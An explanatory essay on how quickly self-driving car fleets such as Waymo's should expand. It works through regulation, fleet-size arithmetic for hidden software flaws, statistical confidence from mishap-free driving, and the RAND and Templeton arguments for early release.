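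China issued a mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026, effective 1 July 2027. 肖 reports that lawmakers received a draft traffic law that month, under which the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for traffic violations committed while the automated system is driving. This rule would give companies a reason to look for violations that have not yet hurt anybody. In the same interview, Sifakis contrasts China's rules and compliance tests with the American reliance on figures that companies publish themselves. He thinks the Chinese approach may slow the technology but will be an advantage in the long run.

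In the United States, no federal agency approves a car before release. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, many of which concern equipment such as mirrors, cameras and airbags. NHTSA can then order or negotiate a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. The agency is planning performance standards for automated driving, which could set a minimum for known tasks, such as stopping for a school bus, but a test can include only situations that its designers have thought of.

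California requires permits for driverless cars, and it revised its rules in April 2026. The state can restrict a permit when new evidence appears, as it did when it banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. It can do this even if nobody foresaw the hazard, but only after somebody has noticed the dangerous behaviour and reported it.

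## How fast to expand the fleet, and what delay costs

An operator with permission to release its cars still has to decide how many to put on the road at once. If the cars have an undiscovered flaw, the size of the fleet affects how many people get hurt before engineers fix it.

Suppose the flaw makes a car drive dangerously once every 10 million miles, and one in 20 of these failures seriously injures somebody. A 5-million-mile test has a 39% chance of triggering the flaw, so the operator will probably release the cars with it. Suppose also that engineers notice the first failure in service immediately and need four weeks to repair the software, and that the cars keep driving during the repair.

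| | Fleet driving 5 million miles a week | Fleet driving 50 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until the first failure | 2 weeks | 1.4 days |
| Further failures expected during the repair | 2 | 20 |
| Serious injuries expected from those failures | 0.1 | 1 |

The larger fleet finds the flaw sooner but does ten times as much harm during the four weeks engineers take to repair it. Both fleets drive an average of 10 million miles before the first failure, so the expected harm up to that point is the same.

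The first failure may go unnoticed, for instance if a car runs a red light at an empty intersection. If engineers notice only one failure in five, either fleet will have five failures on average before anyone starts on the repair. This takes the small fleet ten weeks and the large one one week. Failures during the repair period bring the totals to 7 for the small fleet and 25 for the large one. If nobody notices until someone is seriously hurt, the totals rise to 22 and 40. Keeping the fleet small therefore protects people much less if the operator isn't watching closely.

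The operator can withdraw the cars, or keep them away from the kind of place where the failure happened, before the repair is ready. If it does so within a day, the expected number of further failures in the large fleet falls from 20 to 0.7.

### Expanding in steps

Operators can limit the harm from hidden flaws by expanding in steps. They start with a few cars on easier roads. Before each step, they decide how far the cars must drive, which results would allow the next step, and which would make them stop or go back a step.

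In the example, a first step of 30 million miles would have a 95% chance of revealing the flaw, and the small fleet would take six weeks to drive it. If the flaw appeared only once per 100 million miles, the chance would be 26%, and the operator would probably expand with the flaw still in the software. But a fleet ten times as large would have two further failures during a four-week repair, no more than the small fleet had with the more common flaw. Each step removes most of the flaws that would be too frequent for the next fleet size. This works less well if hazards have a heavy tail, because very many flaws may remain.

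Deaths are too rare to use as a stopping criterion for a short expansion step, so the operator needs to count more frequent events, such as running red lights or entering closed lanes. It also helps to change one thing at a time. If an operator adds freeways, a new city and new software in the same week and dangerous events become more common, engineers will struggle to tell which change caused the increase.

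### How much one step proves about the next

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how far a fleet may drive, given that it has driven without a mishap so far. Their measure of safety is the probability that the cars will have no mishap over a stated future distance. The assessor decides what counts as a mishap, such as a crash or a dangerous event that might have caused one.

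Before the driving starts, the assessor states how sure they are that the software has no flaw capable of causing a mishap. The method assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the assessor is 92% sure. Then, of 1,000 imaginary car designs, 920 never have a mishap, and in the worst case the other 80 average one every 2.7 million miles. After a million miles, the 920 flawless designs and about 55 of the flawed ones have had no mishaps. About 47 of those 55 will have one over the next five million miles, which is 4.8% of the 975 designs that had none in the first million. The assessor can therefore be 95% confident that a car that has driven a million miles without a mishap will drive five million more without one.

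A rate of one mishap per 2.7 million miles is the worst case. A car with more frequent mishaps would probably have had one already, and a car with rarer mishaps would be more likely to drive the next five million miles without one.

Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the further distance that the driving record supports. If the fleet stays the same size, two clean months support the next ten. A growing fleet covers that distance sooner. If cars join at a steady rate, total distance grows with the square of time, and the horizon lasts only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times the period already driven.

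In one of their examples, an operator runs five vehicles in a restricted environment, such as a mine, for two years without a mishap. That record would support a horizon of another ten years with the same five vehicles, but only ten months once the operator starts adding ten vehicles a month. If the operator instead adds three a month for a year and then ten a month, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. By the same arithmetic, a fleet that doubles every six months has a horizon of about 15 months however long it has been driving, because its total distance increases sixfold in that time.

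The result depends heavily on how sure the assessor was at the start. An assessor who is 82% sure that the software is flawless can be 95% confident of driving only as far again without a failure, and one who is 50% sure can be that confident for only a fifth of that distance. When Waymo returned to freeways in June 2026 with repaired software, 98 days passed before the next reported incident in a closed lane. If the fleet and its routes had stayed the same, an assessor who had been 92% sure of the repair could have claimed another 16 months without such an incident, but one who had been 50% sure could have claimed only about 20 days. Waymo's previous remedy had already failed, so 50% would have been the more sensible starting point.

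Under this method, a single mishap removes all confidence. That is reasonable early on, when a mishap is a strong sign of trouble, but a large fleet will eventually have one even if its cars are acceptably safe. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend the method for road cars only early in their release.

In *SCSC Talk* (2022), the abstract of a talk, Koopman argues that using a mishap-free start to justify more driving exposes other road users to undue risk, and that releasing software updates in phases has the same problem. He proposes basing expansion on the safety case instead. An operator could do this by using the safety performance indicators of UL 4600 to identify claims in the safety case that driving has contradicted, and explaining each one before the next expansion. A fleet could then fail to qualify for expansion even if it had never crashed.

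### Carrying evidence to new roads and new software

The calculation assumes that the car and its surroundings don't change. If they do, Bishop and colleagues would still count the miles driven before the change if the operator can convincingly show that the change hasn't made the car less safe.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an assessor who is fairly sure but not certain that a car fails no more often in its new conditions. In their example, the car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city with the same software. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones. The assessor is 90% sure that the car fails no more often in summer, and 80% sure for each season that it fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The assessor needs to support the claim that it fails in at most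 one summer scenario in 1,000.

After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident of the claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter driving adds progressively less confidence, because it cannot remove the assessor's doubt about whether summer is no worse.

The example moves from harder conditions to easier ones, but an operator that expands in steps usually does the opposite, starting on quiet, dry streets and later adding freeways, rain or a busier city. The operator would struggle to argue that the new conditions are no worse, so the old record may be of little use when the operator most wants to use it.

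Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. An earlier paper, *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022), covers updates but assumes they are improvements, as Salako and Muhammad explain. That assumption can fail, as it did when Waymo's August 2025 update introduced the fault that made its cars drive past stopped school buses.

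An operator can send an update to a few cars first, but this may take a long time to reveal a flaw. Waymo's school-bus fault led to about one traffic citation per 1.2 million miles. If the company had given the update to one car in 20 in a fleet driving two million miles a week, the first citation would have come after 12 weeks on average.

### How fast Waymo has grown

Waymo's recalls give a rough record of its fleet's growth. They covered 3,067 cars in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026. If both counts included the whole fleet, it grew by 46% in 11 months, a rate that would double it in about 20 months.

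The number of places grew faster, with Waymo going from six metropolitan areas in February 2026 to 15 in November. Total mileage therefore understates how much of the fleet's driving was new, because a new city adds few miles at first but may add many unfamiliar situations.

Waymo has also scaled back its service when it had to. It stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 and again in November. Outsiders cannot tell what criteria it applied at each step.

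Waymo's reported growth plan would require a much faster pace. Its cars averaged roughly 650 miles a week each in late 2025. At that rate, the 8,000 cars planned for the end of 2026 would drive about 5 million miles a week, about as many as the smaller fleet in the example. The 20,000 cars planned for a year later would drive 13 million miles a week, and the imaginary flaw would cause about five more failures during a four-week repair.

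### The case for speed

Expanding slowly can also lead to more deaths, if the cars are safer than the human drivers they would replace. RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves built a model to estimate how many more. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the model's scenarios for the United States.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
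| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars improve until they are about 90% safer than human drivers in 2035, and in the late one they are nearly perfect by 2040. The technology in the late scenario is therefore only about five years behind, and much of the difference in lives saved comes from the 20 years in which nobody could buy the cars.

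The 10% margin saves few lives directly, because few people own the cars while they are only slightly safer. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer had driven 1% of all miles that year, they would have saved about 37 lives. Most of the benefit comes decades later, when the cars are common and much safer.

Kalra and Groves compared releasing self-driving cars when they are 10% better than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% better, across 500 possible futures. According to passages from their report in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017), early release saved more lives in the short term under nearly all conditions, and in the long term under all of them. In many cases the long-term difference was more than half a million lives.

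These results follow from the user's inputs. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, say that the model does not predict how fast people will adopt self-driving cars or how fast the cars will improve. The user supplies both rates, along with the growth in traffic, the safety of other cars, and whether cars already sold can receive improvements. The model then calculates deaths with and without self-driving cars.

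Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, makes a more radical version of the argument in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, an essay from around the start of 2019. He estimates that a year's delay would lead to 10,000 to 20,000 more deaths in the United States and 300,000 to a million worldwide. He assumes that the fleet starts at 0.25% of its final size and doubles every year, reaching full size in nine or ten years. If it started a year later, it would therefore reach full size about a year later.

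Templeton imagines a terrible early car that kills someone every million miles, about 80 times the human rate. Over its first 100 million miles, it kills 100 people, about 99 more than human drivers would have. A later version kills someone only once every 500 million miles and eventually drives a trillion miles a year. It then causes 2,000 deaths a year where human drivers would have caused 12,500, so each year of delay means 10,500 more deaths. On these numbers, releasing the early car would save lives overall if it brought the later one forward by three and a half days.

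Templeton doesn't recommend such a car. He calls for "aggressive development with reasonable prudence", which includes using safety drivers where a company can afford them and taking special care with pedestrians. He mainly argues that people should have to justify caution as well as risk, because deaths caused by delay are just as real, although nobody will ever know who the victims were.

### What the argument assumes

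In the model, the user enters how safe the cars are when they go on sale, but a real developer doesn't know this. Kalra admits in RAND's article that there is no accepted way to tell whether a car has reached a given level of safety before people use it widely. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as systems whose safety assessments turned out to be badly wrong.

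The harm from overestimating a self-driving car's safety depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose a developer believes its cars are 10% safer than human drivers, but they are actually three times as dangerous. If they drove 1% of American miles, they would cause about 740 extra deaths a year, 20 times the number of lives the developer expected to save. A fleet driving two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in October 2025, covers only about 0.003% of American miles, so the same mistake would cause about two extra deaths a year. Uncertainty about safety is therefore a strong reason to start with a small fleet, but a weaker reason to wait until the cars are almost perfect.

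The argument also assumes that a bad failure won't stop the rollout. Kalra warns that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, which might lead to the most deaths of all. By Templeton's arithmetic, 99 extra deaths are worth accepting to gain three and a half days, but they become a net loss if they delay the later car at all. Uber had to stop all its testing after Elaine Herzberg's death in 2018, and Cruise's driverless service never recovered from the 2023 crash in San Francisco. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* adds that stories of dangerous behavior by individual robotaxis easily overwhelm average safety figures. An operator that wants to save as many lives as possible therefore has to care about rare, shocking failures even if they barely affect its crash rate.

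It is also unclear whether cars need wide release to improve. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* concedes that waiting might lead to few additional deaths if the cars improved quickly without widespread deployment, but calls this implausible. Since then, Waymo's cars appear to have reached a much lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers while driving a tiny fraction of American miles. The comparison is imperfect because it covers crashes rather than deaths, and only the places where Waymo operates. But it suggests that a developer can learn a great deal from a few thousand cars.

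A delay in one step need not delay everything after it, though Templeton expects every year lost at the start to be lost at the end. An operator that takes its cars off freeways for two months can still build cars, drive on city streets and improve the software. In RAND's late scenario, buyers adopt the cars faster and make up some of the lost time, so the cars reach 80% of all miles in 30 years instead of 40. Human drivers would cause about one death a year at two million miles a week, so even a perfect fleet driving that much would save only about one life a year. A two-month pause would therefore lead to many deaths only if it also delayed the time when such cars are common.

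RAND discloses that while Kalra was working on the report, her husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving company he had co-founded. RAND says that neither he nor his companies influenced the work. The model's assumptions are open enough for critics to change, which matters more than the family connection.

The case against requiring nearly perfect cars before any release still holds despite these objections. If a fleet has a good record and its operator can detect and contain new failures, slow growth does real harm, and regulators should take that harm into account. The case for releasing cars widely when they are only slightly better than human drivers, or for expanding a fleet despite unresolved failures, is much weaker. Kalra and Groves don't make that case. Their report suggests that a standard somewhere between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect may save the most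 lives.

### Expanding quickly while staying able to retreat

The expected number of further failures is the fleet's weekly mileage, multiplied by the number of weeks until the operator contains the flaw and by how often the flaw appears per mile. An operator that contains a flaw ten times as fast can therefore run ten times as many cars without more harm from that flaw. In the opening example, the large fleet would do no more harm than the small one if its operator restricted the cars within 2.8 days instead of four weeks.

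To react that quickly, the operator has to investigate dangerous behaviour even when nobody is hurt, and accept reports from police, schools and road crews as well as from its own cars. It must be able to close a type of road or a district to its whole fleet within hours. It also has to keep the previous software ready to reinstall, although reinstalling it may bring back flaws the new version fixed.

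Cutting back service also becomes harder as people come to rely on it. Withdrawing 100 cars inconveniences a few passengers, but withdrawing 20,000 could strand people who have given up their own cars. A fast-growing operator would need to plan for this, for example by keeping its cars running on slower roads when it suspends freeway driving.

A quick response does little against a failure that affects many cars at once, such as a city-wide power cut that leaves hundreds of them blocking the streets, because most of the harm may have begun before anyone notices. For such failures, the number of cars in each city matters more than the total, so an operator could add cars in many cities while limiting the number in each until it has tested how the cars behave together.
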